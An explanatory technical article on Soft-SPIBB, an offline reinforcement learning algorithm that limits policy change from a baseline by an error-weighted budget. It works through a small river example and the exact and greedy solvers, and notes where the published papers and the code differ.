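# Soft-SPIBB: safe policy improvement with an error-weighted budget on policy change

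## Learning from fixed data without doing worse than the current policy

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced Soft-SPIBB, a family of algorithms for offline reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try out actions to collect more data. The Soft-SPIBB algorithms start from a decision rule already in use and shift it towards actions that look better in the record, making smaller shifts where the record has less data.

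The 2019 paper included a proof that, with high probability, the new policy would be at most slightly worse than the old one. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, showed that the proof for the full algorithms relies on an assumption that does not hold in general. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, presented a more restricted variant with a proof, along with a heuristic that performs better but has no proof. They found that the proven bound becomes useful only with huge amounts of data.

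### Decision processes on a small river

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In the Wet Chicken benchmark, one of Scholl's test problems, a boat gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, and it restarts upstream if it goes over. This example uses a simplified version with two positions, upstream and at the edge, and two actions, drifting and paddling against the stream. The reward is 1 for a turn that ends at the edge and 0 for one that ends upstream. From upstream, drifting always takes the boat to the edge, and paddling keeps it where it is. At the edge, the boat stays in place with probability 0.8 if it paddles and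 0.5 if it drifts; otherwise it goes over.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Suppose the boatman currently drifts nine times in ten when upstream and paddles nine times in ten at the edge. This known policy is the baseline policy, π_b. It produces the data, and any replacement must not perform much worse than it does.

The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each further turn of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns later counts for about a third of an immediate one. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

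V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

For the boatman, these are a few linear equations, and solving them gives V = 8.06 upstream and 7.94 at the edge. The action values at the edge are 7.97 for paddling and 7.70 for drifting. Upstream, they are 7.25 for paddling and 8.15 for drifting.

Policy iteration uses such numbers to find a better policy. It computes Q for the current policy, then puts all the probability in each state on the action with the highest Q. Here the improved policy always drifts when upstream and always paddles at the edge, and its values are 8.47 and 8.31. A second round changes nothing, so this policy is optimal. Moving just a little probability from a worse action to a better one is also enough for improvement. By the policy improvement theorem, a new policy is at least as good as π in every state if, in every state, the old Q values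 of the actions it picks average at least V^π(s).

### The estimated model and its lucky samples

The discussion so far assumed that the transition probabilities are known, but in the offline setting they are unknown. Scholl illustrates this with a second person who watches the boatman from the shore for a while and must then get into the boat with a finished strategy. The observer has a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

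The obvious way to use the list is to build an estimated model, M̂. Let N(s,a) be the number of times action a appears in state s in the data. In M̂, the probability of moving from s to s′ under a is the fraction of those N(s,a) occurrences that led to s′, and the reward is their average reward. M̂ is itself a decision process, so policy iteration runs on it without change and returns the policy that would be best if M̂ were correct.

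Suppose the observer saw twenty turns at the edge, and the boatman paddled on eighteen of them and drifted on two. The boat had a one in four chance of surviving both drifts. If it did, drifting at the edge is perfectly safe in M̂, and policy iteration on M̂ chooses to drift everywhere. In M̂ this policy has a value of 10, from a reward of 1 on every turn forever. On the real river its values are 6.90 upstream and 6.55 at the edge, below the 8.06 and 7.94 that the boatman was already getting.

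Bad luck would have done far less damage. Had the boat gone over both times, M̂ would have undervalued drifting at the edge, and the optimiser would have left alone an action that deserved to be left alone. This asymmetry is general. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name: whoever ranks options by noisy estimates and takes the top one tends to get an option with an inflated estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put it into a bound for learning from fixed data. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy, Ĵ(π) for its estimated value, π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the one with the highest estimate. Then

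J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min_π { [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] } + max_π { Ĵ(π) − J(π) }

The first term is small if at least one good policy has an estimate that is not much too low. The last term is the largest overestimate among all policies, so it is small only if no policy has a badly inflated estimate. That condition is hard to meet when there are far more policies than data. Buckman and colleagues also point out that the problem occurs even in a tabular problem with two states, without neural networks or any other approximation.

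In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) tested plain optimisation on M̂ in a grid of 25 cells with four moves, where a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. Their baseline had a performance of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. They drew a dataset, trained a policy and measured its true performance, and repeated this 100,000 times. Plain optimisation improved on the baseline on average, but it also produced catastrophic policies fairly often, which the mean alone does not show.

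Laroche and colleagues measured the worst runs with the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The X%-CVaR is the mean performance of the worst X% of runs, so the 1%-CVaR here averages the worst 1,000. By this measure plain optimisation did poorly, at times even on very large datasets. Their explanation, as in the river example, is that the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains them only once or twice. A second experiment supports this. When the data came from a uniformly random policy, which chooses every action equally often, plain optimisation became safe with 100 recorded trajectories. Uneven coverage therefore seems to cause more of the harm than a shortage of data.

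### What counts as a safe improvement

"Safe" has a narrow statistical meaning in this literature. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a performance floor and a risk level δ, and called an algorithm safe if its chance of returning a policy below the floor is at most δ. Safe policy improvement ties the floor to the baseline. In the form that Scholl gives it, a policy π learned from a dataset D is an approximate safe improvement on π_b if

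Pr_D( V^π(s) ≥ V^π_b(s) − ζ for every state s ) ≥ 1 − δ

The values are those in the true process, and the probability runs over all the datasets that the baseline might have produced.

ζ is the amount of return that the new policy may lose and still count as an "improvement". With ζ = 0.5, the boatman's replacement may be worth as little as 7.56 upstream and 7.44 at the edge. δ is the share of datasets that may lead to a larger loss. With δ = 0.05, that is one dataset in twenty, and the definition doesn't limit how large the loss can be for those datasets. The 1%-CVaR is a useful addition because it accounts for the size of the worst failures.

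Definitions differ in where the inequality must hold. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) requires it only at the initial state, which is weaker than requiring it at every state. The paper also stresses that the guarantee is only relative to the baseline, which is true of every version, so if the baseline sends the boat over the waterfall once a day, a policy that does the same counts as safe.

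Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies the definition with ζ and δ both zero, so the difficulty is in improving on it. Laroche and colleagues aim to find the policy with the highest value in M̂, provided it is at most ζ worse than the baseline in every model statistically compatible with the data. Solving this exactly is impractical for all but small problems. The closely related task of maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Practical algorithms instead search a smaller set of policies that are easier to compare reliably with the baseline.

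### The cutoff in SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues built SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) on this idea, and Soft-SPIBB is its direct successor. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) still lists SPIBB among the most commonly used methods for the problem. SPIBB needs the baseline policy as well as the data. The user picks a cutoff N_∧, and the algorithm marks as uncertain every state-action pair that appears fewer than N_∧ times in the data. For those pairs it falls back on the baseline, which is what "bootstrapping" means here.

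The main version, Π_b-SPIBB, copies the baseline's probability for every uncertain state-action pair. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. As in ordinary policy iteration, the algorithm then evaluates the resulting policy on M̂ and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

A looser version, Π_≤b-SPIBB, treats the baseline's probability for an uncertain pair as a ceiling. The new policy may take the action less often than the baseline does, or never, but not more often. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with one improvement step in a state with four actions, two of them uncertain:

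| Action | Estimated value | Sampling | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | below cutoff | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a2 | 2 | sufficient | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 3 | sufficient | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a4 | 4 | below cutoff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Plain optimisation would always choose a4, the action with the highest and least reliable estimate. Both versions of SPIBB keep the probability of a4 at 0.2 and improve on the baseline by choosing a3 more often. They differ on a1, which has a low estimated value based on little data. Π_b-SPIBB still chooses it one time in ten, while Π_≤b-SPIBB never does. The average estimated value in the state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 and 3.2 respectively.

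On the river, with a cutoff of 10, drifting at the edge has a count of only 2, so neither version can raise its probability above the boatman's 0.1, however good the lucky drifts make it look in M̂. But Π_b-SPIBB cannot improve the policy at the edge. The state has only two actions, and their probabilities must add up to one, so fixing the probability of the action with 2 samples also fixes that of the action with 18.

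Laroche and colleagues proved that Π_b-SPIBB meets the safety condition, measured at the initial state, with a ζ that depends on the cutoff N_∧. A higher N_∧ tightens the guarantee but leaves fewer pairs free to change. They have no such proof for Π_≤b-SPIBB, but in most of their experiments it was safer than Π_b-SPIBB and performed better. This advantage disappeared when a random policy collected the data. They suggest that Π_≤b-SPIBB benefits from a decent baseline's tendency to take better-than-average actions, which a random policy lacks. Engelen and colleagues note that the theory requires such large samples that in practice people set N_∧ by hand as a tuning parameter.

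The scheme's weakness is its sharp cutoff. Nadjahi and colleagues describe it as a rule under which the policy for a pair may be "changed totally, or not at all". With N_∧ = 10, Π_b-SPIBB freezes the policy for a pair that appears 9 times in the data and lets it change freely for a pair that appears 11 times. Yet the standard bounds on estimation error shrink with the square root of the count, so the bound for the first pair is only about 11% wider than for the second. The pair with 11 samples is also treated the same as one with 10,000, for which the bound is about 30 times narrower. Soft-SPIBB replaces the cutoff with a budget, and each policy change uses some of it in proportion to the error bound for the action.

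## The constraint: a budget on policy change in each state

Like SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB looks for the policy with the highest value in M̂ within a restricted set of policies. The difference is in the set. Nadjahi and colleagues admit a policy π if, in every state s,

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The second factor is the change in the probability of action a. The error function e(s,a) bounds how wrong the estimates for that state-action pair may be, and the user sets the budget ε. A policy that satisfies the inequality in every state is called a constrained policy.

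*Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2018), an early version of the work, describes ε as a "local error budget". The budget is local because each state has its own, so a policy that uses less than its budget in one state cannot exceed the budget in another. The aim of working state by state is older. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) criticized existing methods for either adopting a new policy everywhere or returning the baseline, which wastes data when some states are well sampled and others are not.

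The product of error and change has a direct meaning. Suppose the new policy picks only the next action in s, and the baseline takes over afterwards. The gain over the baseline is then

Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) · Q^π_b(s,a)

The optimiser has only estimates of these Q values. Let V_max be the largest possible absolute value of a return, which is 10 on the river. If each estimate is off by at most e(s,a)·V_max, the estimated gain is off by at most V_max times the left side of the constraint, and so by at most ε·V_max. This bound covers one decision in one state. A policy that departs from the baseline in every state needs a longer argument, and Scholl and colleagues showed that the 2019 argument fails for the full algorithms.

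### Two error functions

The error function comes from Petrik and colleagues, who used it to mark out the set of models compatible with the data. They defined it as a bound on the L1 distance between the true and the estimated next-state probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. It could come from sample counts or from knowledge of the domain. Nadjahi and colleagues compute it from counts, in two versions:

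e_P(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ) )

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) · log(2|S||A| / δ) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. e_P bounds the errors of the model: the L1 distance is at most e_P, and the error in the mean reward is at most e_P times the largest possible reward. e_Q bounds the error in the baseline's action value, in units of V_max. Each bound is meant to hold for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

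The extra factor in e_P reflects how much there is to estimate. An action value is one number per pair. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded samples strays from its expected value. For N returns between −V_max and V_max, the chance of an error above t·V_max is at most 2·exp(−N·t²/2). Setting this equal to δ/(|S||A|), so that the chances for all pairs add up to at most δ, and solving for t gives e_Q. (The inequality applies directly to a Monte Carlo estimate, the average of the returns observed after the pair. Nadjahi and colleagues also use e_Q for values computed from M̂, a step that Scholl disputes.)

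A transition model has a distribution over next states for each state-action pair. The L1 distance between two such distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. The bound has to hold for all 2^|S| such sets, so 2^|S| appears inside the logarithm. Scholl's thesis has |A| in that exponent, apparently by mistake, since the sets consist of states.

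With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 1, the logarithm is 6.0 for e_Q and 40.6 for e_P. This makes e_P 2.6 times as large as e_Q, so a state-action pair needs almost seven times as many samples to bring e_P down to the same value. With 1,000 states, e_P is 8.8 times e_Q. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so in the 50-state problem e_P is uninformative for any pair with fewer than 21 samples.

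Both e_P and e_Q shrink as one over the square root of the count, so for sampled pairs they differ only by a constant factor. Using e_P in place of e_Q in the 50-state problem therefore has the same effect on the constraint as dividing ε by 2.6. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.05 likewise raises every e_Q by 22%, so ε and δ act as a single parameter for the optimiser. The experiment script that accompanies the 2019 paper, *soft_randomMDPs_main.py*, fixes δ at 1 and tries values of ε from 0.1 to 5. If δ is read as a probability, setting it to 1 guarantees nothing, and Scholl objects that the choice makes no sense for anyone who wants the theoretical guarantee.

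### What a transfer of probability costs

Starting from the baseline, moving an amount m of probability from action i to action j changes both probabilities by m, so the cost is

m · (e_i + e_j)

Moving probability from one action to another uses little of the budget only if the data cover both actions well. Lowering the probability of a rarely seen action uses as much of the budget as raising it by the same amount. Scholl and colleagues later dropped this symmetry in a heuristic variant.

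At the edge of the waterfall, where the observer saw 18 turns of paddling and 2 of drifting, e_Q is 0.48 for paddling and 1.44 for drifting (with two states, two actions and δ = 1). Moving 0.1 of probability between them uses 0.19 of the budget. If the budget is 0.2 and paddling looks better in the data, the new policy can stop drifting altogether, an improvement that Π_b-SPIBB with a cutoff of 10 ruled out. If the two lucky drifts make drifting look safe, the policy can raise its probability from 0.10 to at most 0.204. Π_b-SPIBB would have left it at 0.10, so the extra freedom allows a worse policy when the sample is misleading.

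Each unit of probability moved between actions counts twice, once for the action it leaves and once for the action it goes to, so the 2018 paper writes the budget as 2ε. The 2019 paper writes ε, but its script still passes 2ε to the solver. The same value of ε can therefore give budgets that differ by a factor of two between the papers and the code. All figures for budget use given here follow the 2019 inequality.

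### A state with four actions

The example below shows one state, with four actions, from a 50-state problem. The baseline mostly takes the two actions with the lowest estimated values, and the action with the highest estimate has only three samples. With δ = 1, the errors are almost exactly round numbers.

| Action | Baseline | Count | Estimated value | e_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 48 | 1 | 0.5 |
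| a2 | 0.40 | 48 | 2 | 0.5 |
| a3 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.2 | 1 |
| a4 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Moving 0.1 of probability from a1 to a2 costs 0.10. Moving it from a1 to a3 costs 0.15, and from a1 to a4 it costs 0.25. The same formula puts a price on the moves that other methods would make in this state:

| Policy | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | Average estimated value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0 |
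| Π_b-SPIBB, cutoff 20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| Π_b-SPIBB, cutoff 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.24 | 1.275 |
| Plain optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.425 |

With a cutoff of 20, a3 and a4 are both uncertain, so Π_b-SPIBB can only move the 0.45 probability of a1 to a2. The error-weighted change is 0.45 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. With a cutoff of 10, only a4 is uncertain, and Π_b-SPIBB moves all the probability of a1 and a2 to a3. The error-weighted change is then 0.45 · 1.5 + 0.40 · 1.5 = 1.275, nearly three times as much. The data are the same in both rows, but a3 has 12 samples, so lowering the cutoff from 20 to 10 raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.95.

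A budget between 0.45 and 1.275 allows the first of these moves and rules out the second. It also allows many policies that neither cutoff can produce, such as one that takes a3 a third of the time, or one that raises the probability of a4 by a few percentage points. The algorithms search for the best policy the budget allows.

With a budget of zero, the optimiser must keep the baseline policy. In this state, a budget of 2.425 or more lets it put all the probability on a4, as it would without the constraint.

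### SPIBB as a special case

Π_b-SPIBB satisfies the same inequality with a cruder error function, where e(s,a) is infinite for every pair below the cutoff N_∧ and ε/2 for every other pair. Any change to a pair with infinite error would exceed the budget, so the policy has to copy the baseline there. For the remaining pairs, the weighted sum is ε/2 times the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Those changes sum to at most 2, because a policy can remove at most 1 of probability and add at most 1. The weighted sum therefore never exceeds ε, so the policy can change those pairs freely, as in Π_b-SPIBB.

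The reduction also shows how much of the budget the hard cutoff leaves unused. In the four-action example, a pair with exactly 20 samples would have an error of 0.77, so the matching budget is twice that, about 1.55. With this budget, Soft-SPIBB allows every policy that Π_b-SPIBB allows at cutoff 20. But the change Π_b-SPIBB actually makes uses only 0.45, since a1 and a2 have 48 samples each and less than half of the probability moves. Soft-SPIBB can use the remaining 1.1 to change the probabilities of a3 and a4.

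A larger set of policies does not by itself improve results, because the additional policies rely on less certain estimates. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), a follow-up that builds on both methods, describes the trade-off as a looser theoretical bound in return for a less constrained search.

### Actions that never appear in the data

If a state-action pair has no samples, both formulas divide by zero and the error is infinite. The 2018 paper gives such pairs their baseline probability and applies the budget to the rest. The published code, *spibb.py*, also sets the error to infinity, and its exact solver fixes the pair's probability at the baseline's value. An action missing from the data therefore keeps its 5% if the baseline takes it 5% of the time, and stays at zero if the baseline never takes it, however good it may be. In a state with no data, the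 new policy is the baseline.

This rule is stricter than the statistics require. True and estimated action values both lie between −V_max and V_max, so an estimate can be off by at most 2·V_max, and an error of 2 already represents complete ignorance. (Scholl considers a cap of this kind for e_P, for which the maximum is also 2.) The three samples of a4 give an error of 2, so they make the bound no tighter than it would be with no samples. Yet the policy may use some of its budget to raise a4's probability, while it may not change an unseen action's probability at all.

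The difference is justified because M̂ has no observed transitions from which to estimate the value of an unseen pair. With a cap of 2, a budget of 1 would let the policy move a probability of 0.4 from a1 to an untried action, based on whatever default value the program had assigned to it.

### Why limits on step size do not suit fixed data

Other reinforcement learning algorithms also limit how far a policy may change. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, mixes a small share of the greedy policy into the current one at each step. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the average divergence between the current policy and the next. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a narrow range. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that such methods are poorly suited to learning from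 fixed data.

One reason is that these limits restrict how far each update can move from the previous policy. That works when the program can act between updates, because taking a4 more often also produces more samples of a4, which soon show whether the high estimate was luck. Laroche and colleagues point out that conservative policy iteration assumes access to the environment, and even the ability to restart it at will, to estimate the advantage of a change precisely enough.

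On fixed data the estimate does not change, and small steps add up. Suppose each step mixes 10% of the greedy policy into the current one, and a4 keeps the highest estimated value. The probability of a4 rises from 0.05 to 0.145 after one step and to 0.88 after twenty, though the estimate still rests on the same three samples. Laroche and colleagues make a similar criticism of some policy gradient methods with safe step sizes, which eventually converge to the optimal policy of M̂. Soft-SPIBB measures every change from π_b, so its steps cannot add up to more than the budget, however many iterations it runs.

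Capping the total change in probability from π_b, with all actions weighted equally, would not be enough. A cap that allows the 0.45 of a1 to move to a2 also allows it to move to a4, and the optimiser will choose a4 because its estimate is higher. That raises the probability of the least-sampled action tenfold. Under the error-weighted budget, moving the 0.45 to a2 counts as 0.45 against the budget, while moving it to a4 counts as 1.125.

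A limit on probability ratios, as in PPO, holds back rare actions to some extent. A 20% limit would let the probability of a4 rise from 0.05 to at most 0.06 in one update. But the limit depends on the action's probability under the current policy, not on the size of the dataset. With a hundred times as much data, a4 would have 300 samples and an error of 0.2 instead of 2, but the limit would still be 0.06.

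## Computing the best policy within the budget

The goal is to find the policy with the highest value in M̂ among those the budget permits. Nadjahi and colleagues use policy iteration with a modified improvement step. Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves each step as a linear program, while Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses a greedy procedure that runs much faster but can miss the optimum.

### The policy-iteration loop

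The program first computes the error e(s,a) of every state-action pair from the counts. It starts with the baseline as its current policy, π_0 = π_b, and then repeats two steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Evaluation: compute Q_k(s,a), the action values of the current policy π_k in M̂, by solving the linear equations that connect Q and V.
2. Improvement: in each state s, choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σ_a Q_k(s,a) · π(a|s), subject to Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε. These probabilities make up the next policy.

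The loop ends when the action values stop changing. The 2019 paper sets the threshold for the square root of the summed squared changes at 10⁻¹⁰ and doesn't limit the number of rounds. The published code, *spibb.py*, uses a threshold of 10⁻⁹ and stops after 1,000 rounds even if the values are still changing.

In every round, the constraint limits change from π_b rather than from the previous policy, so the set of permitted policies stays the same. The current policy is always in that set, so an exact solver does at least as well as keeping it. By the policy improvement theorem, the value in M̂ therefore never falls from one round to the next.

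The loop also ends at the best permitted policy overall, because each state has its own budget. The set of action probabilities allowed in one state is fixed, whatever is chosen in the others. Choosing from these sets is therefore still an ordinary decision process, for which policy iteration finds the optimum. This argument would fail if all states shared a single budget, because the best choice in one state would depend on how much of the budget the others had used.

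### Exact-Soft-SPIBB: a linear program for each state

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers find its exact optimum. The objective Σ_a Q_k(s,a) · π(a|s) is linear in the probabilities, but the budget constraint contains absolute values, which make it nonlinear. Writing out every combination of signs would turn the constraint into 2^|A| linear inequalities, which is 16 for four actions and more than a million for twenty.

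Nadjahi and colleagues avoid this with one auxiliary variable z_a per action, which stands for an upper limit on the change in that action's probability. For a fixed state s, the program is

maximise Σ_a Q_k(s,a) · π(a|s)

subject to

Σ_a π(a|s) = 1, and π(a|s) ≥ 0 for every a

π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ≤ z_a for every a

π_b(a|s) − π(a|s) ≤ z_a for every a

Σ_a e(s,a) · z_a ≤ ε

The two middle lines force z_a to be at least the absolute change, and a larger z_a would only use up more of the budget. The program therefore has the same solutions for π as the original problem. It replaces the budget constraint with 2|A| + 1 inequalities, which is 9 for four actions and 41 for twenty.

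The four-action state from the previous section shows what the solver does. Its baseline is (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05), the estimated values are 1, 2, 3.2 and 4, and the errors are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Each possible transfer has a gain and a cost per unit of probability:

| Transfer | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| a1 to a3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
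| a1 to a4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| a2 to a3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| a2 to a4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| a3 to a4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.27 |

Moving probability from a1 to a3 makes the best use of the budget. With ε = 0.6, the budget allows a move of 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, which is less than a1's baseline probability of 0.45. The exact solution is therefore (0.05, 0.40, 0.50, 0.05), which raises the average estimated value from 1.77 to 2.65, a gain of 0.88. Action a4 has the highest estimate but keeps its baseline probability, because it has only three samples and its error is so large that moving probability to it would use too much of the budget.

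At a cutoff of 20, Π_b-SPIBB moved 0.45 of probability from a1 to a2, which used a budget of 0.45 and gained 0.45. With the same budget, the linear program moves 0.3 from a1 to a3 and gains 0.66.

The 2019 paper names the simplex method as its solver. This method moves along the corners of the feasible region until no neighbouring corner is better. Scholl noticed that the code calls a SciPy routine without specifying a method, so it used the default, an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the inside of the region. The code still labels the algorithm "Soft_SPIBB_simplex". Scholl does not regard the difference as fundamental, because both methods solve the same problem and should in theory agree.

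Scholl and colleagues ran into numerical issues with Exact-Soft-SPIBB and their own exact variant, and left both out of their experiments. They do not describe the issues. The published code already corrects one numerical error by setting any slightly negative probability from the solver to zero.

### Approx-Soft-SPIBB: a greedy transfer of probability

Approx-Soft-SPIBB replaces the linear program with a series of transfers from bad actions to better ones. Scholl's version of the pseudo-code follows the published implementation more closely than the one in the 2019 paper. In each state it works as follows, where the donor is the action that loses probability and the receiver is the one that gains it:

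1. Start from the baseline probabilities, with the remaining budget E equal to ε.
2. Sort the actions by Q_k and take each in turn as the donor d, beginning with the lowest value.
3. Set the movable probability to the smaller of π(d|s) and E / (2e_d).
4. Rank the possible receivers r by (Q_k(s,r) − Q_k(s,d)) / e_r, the gain in value per unit of the receiver's error, and go through them from the highest ratio down. Stop on reaching the donor itself, whose ratio is zero, since every action after it has a lower value.
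5. For each receiver, transfer m, the smaller of the movable probability and E / (2e_r).
6. Subtract m from the movable probability and m · (e_d + e_r) from E, then go on to the next receiver.

For a donor's first receiver, the two limits with a 2 in the denominator keep the transfer within the budget because they hold m · e_d and m · e_r each to at most half of E. But the procedure sets the donor's limit only once, so a later receiver with a small error can push the total above ε. Suppose E is 0.6 and the donor has a probability of 0.6 and an error of 0.5. If the first receiver has an error of 1, it gets 0.3, which uses 0.45 of the budget. If the next has an error of 0.1, it gets the other 0.3, which uses another 0.18 and brings the total to 0.63. Recalculating the donor's limit before each transfer would prevent this. Actions that never appear in the data neither gain nor lose probability,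 because their infinite error makes the limit zero.

In the example with ε = 0.6, the first donor is a1. Its limit in step 3 is 0.6 / (2 · 0.5) = 0.6, so all of its 0.45 can be moved. The ratios for the receivers are 2.2 for a3, 2.0 for a2 and 1.5 for a4. The limit for a3 is 0.6 / (2 · 1) = 0.3, so 0.3 moves from a1 to a3. This uses 0.45 of the budget and leaves 0.15. The next receiver is a2, with a limit of 0.15 / (2 · 0.5) = 0.15, which equals what a1 has left. Moving that 0.15 to a2 uses up the budget.

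The result is (0, 0.55, 0.40, 0.05), with a gain of 0.3 · 2.2 + 0.15 · 1 = 0.81 instead of 0.88. The greedy step chose the right receiver first but moved too little probability to it, because the limit for a3 is computed as if the donor had the same error as the receiver. The error of a1 is only half as large, so the budget allowed a transfer of 0.4. The remaining 0.15 of budget was used on a2 for a gain of 0.15, but it could have moved another 0.1 from a1 to a3 for a gain of 0.22.

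The ranking also ignores the donor's error. It places a2 ahead of a4 as a receiver (2.0 against 1.5), although a4 gives more value per unit of budget when both the donor's and receiver's errors are counted (1.20 against 1.00). In this state, changing only the limit to E / (e_d + e_r) would produce the exact answer.

Correcting the limit would not always be enough, because the procedure also orders the donors by value alone. For example, a state might have three actions with values 1, 2 and 3.2, errors 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and baseline probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The lowest-valued action now has few samples, so moving probability away from it uses a lot of the budget. With a budget of 0.4, the exact solution leaves that action's probability unchanged, moves all 0.40 of the second action's probability to the third, and gains 0.48. The greedy step starts with the first action, uses more than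 half of the budget on it, and ends with a gain of 0.40.

How much the approximation loses also depends on the size of the budget. In the four-action state the gains are:

| Budget | Exact | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 2.425 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5.1 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

A budget of 2.425 is enough for the exact solver to put all the probability on a4. The greedy step first moves the probability of a1 and a2 to a3, which has the better ratio, and then has to move it to a4. It deducts the error of a3 both when the probability arrives and when it leaves. Its deductions total 2.14, although the final policy's error-weighted distance from the baseline is only 1.56. The greedy step needs about twice the budget to put all the probability on a4.

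At the edge of the waterfall, where there are only two actions and the budget is 0.2, the exact solver could reduce the probability of drifting from 0.10 to 0 if paddling looked better. The greedy step in Approx-Soft-SPIBB reduces it only to 0.03 and leaves a third of the budget unused. If the lucky drifts make drifting look better, the greedy step raises the probability to 0.17, while the exact solver raises it to 0.204. So for the same ε, Approx-Soft-SPIBB is often more cautious. This may partly explain why, in the 2019 benchmark, the exact version did slightly better on average and slightly worse in its worst runs.

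The pseudo-code in Nadjahi and colleagues' 2019 paper differs from the published code in one respect. In the pseudo-code, each donor gives probability only to the receiver with the highest ratio, and the procedure then moves to the next donor even if the first still has probability to give. In the example, this leaves 0.15 on a1 and yields roughly (0.15, 0.33, 0.47, 0.06), a gain of 0.76. The pseudo-code never exceeds the budget because it recalculates both limits for every transfer. Implementing it will produce somewhat different policies from those of the published code.

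### Accepting only local improvements

Approx-Soft-SPIBB restarts from the baseline in every round, and its greedy step may fail to find the previous round's policy again. Nadjahi and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then cycle between two or more policies forever.

In the example, a small change in value can make the greedy step choose a worse policy. Suppose the first round returns (0, 0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and in the next evaluation the value of a2 rises from 2 to 2.2 while the others stay the same. With a1 as the donor, the ratio is now 2.4 for a2 and 2.2 for a3, so the greedy step moves all 0.45 of a1's probability to a2 and has little budget left for a3. The new policy has an average value of 2.48, compared with 2.69 for the old one under the same updated values. If switching to the worse policy then changes later states' contributions so that the value of a2 falls back to 2, the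 next round restores the first policy and the cycle repeats.

The remedy is a check in each state. The algorithm adopts the new probabilities in s only if

Σ_a π_new(a|s) · Q_k(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π_k(a|s) · Q_k(s,a)

and otherwise keeps the old ones. In the example it would keep the policy with 2.69. Each state passes or fails on its own, so the next policy can combine new probabilities in some states with old ones in others. The budget applies to each state separately, so combining them does not break the constraint.

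With this rule, the values in M̂ never fall, so the loop cannot cycle through a worse policy. Two policies with equal values could still alternate, but the loop would stop because its stopping test uses the values. Because the improvement step is greedy, the loop can still stop at a policy that an exact solver would improve further. The code for Exact-Soft-SPIBB does not include this rule, and in theory does not need it, because its solver always includes the old policy among the candidates it compares.

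### Running time

Both algorithms spend time on counting, which takes longer for larger datasets, and on evaluation. Evaluation requires solving a system with one equation for each state-action pair, which takes O(|S|³|A|³) operations (the O means that the number of operations grows at most in proportion to this expression). A problem with 50 states and 4 actions has 200 equations, so the expression equals 200³, or 8 million.

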